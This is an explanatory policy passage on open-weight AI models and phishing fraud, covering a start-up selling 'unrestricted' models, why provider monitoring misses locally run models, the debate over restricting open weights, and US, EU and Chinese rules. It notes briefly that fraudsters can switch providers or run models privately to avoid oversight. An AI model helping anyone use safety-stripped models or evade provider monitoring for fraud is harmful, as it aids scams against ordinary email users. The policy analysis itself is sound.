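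Some companies market their AI models as unrestricted. In October, Wright (2026) reported on one such start-up in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) notes that the start-up's models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse. A fraudster turned away by one company can therefore try another, unless the law requires all of them to check their customers.

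When a fraudster runs a model locally, no rental company sees the requests. If the fraudster instead rents a bare server and installs a model on it, the server's owner does not normally read them. Generating all the tailored emails in the Braunschweig experiment took only about $100 of rented computing. Monitoring by rental companies is therefore most useful against people who need a very large model, which phishing rarely requires.

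### Arguments over restricting open weights

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagree publicly about open weights. Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, while Amodei favours more caution. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, notes the large commercial interests involved. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and has moved to buy Hugging Face.

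The case for restriction depends heavily on the fact that release is permanent, whereas a mistaken decision to delay is much easier to correct.

Restricting open-weight models would also sacrifice their benefits. AISI points out that users can run these models without sending data to the developer, and can rely on a model that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, quoted in the MIT Technology Review article, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

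Defenders against fraud also benefit from open-weight models when they screen staff email with a local model. If governments restricted these models, honest firms would comply, but criminals could keep using copies they already had.

A restriction in one country might also lead people to switch models rather than use fewer. Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

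Others want conditions on release instead of a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend combining technical safeguards, new standards and preparation by society.

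Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. That view may be too pessimistic for the most advanced hacking models, which few people can run. But it applies well to phishing, because criminals could keep using existing small models even if new releases were banned worldwide.

### Rules in the United States, the EU and China

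US policy places more checks on closed models than on open-weight ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models before release. Under the testing framework that followed in August, developers voluntarily submit closed US models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework leaves out US open-weight models, though the government might review them later if their abilities improve sharply.

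Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that by October it was still unclear exactly which models the framework covered.

Export controls also work better on closed models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer could not disable a model worldwide after publishing its weights. In November, the department's export-control bureau issued a rule that instead covers remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026), but it is unlikely to affect someone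 whose phishing model fits on one graphics card.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the United States had not banned these models by mid-October but had taken narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions.

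The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that do must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Models small enough to run on a single graphics card normally fall below that threshold.

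The European Parliament has also approved a ban on AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and on systems without reasonable safeguards against making them, according to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*. An equivalent rule for phishing would be hard to write, because phishing messages can look like ordinary business email, which makes it hard to define a reasonable safeguard.

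China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and place duties on whoever operates them. A fraudster in another country who privately runs a downloaded Chinese model offers no such service, so the measures do not cover that use.
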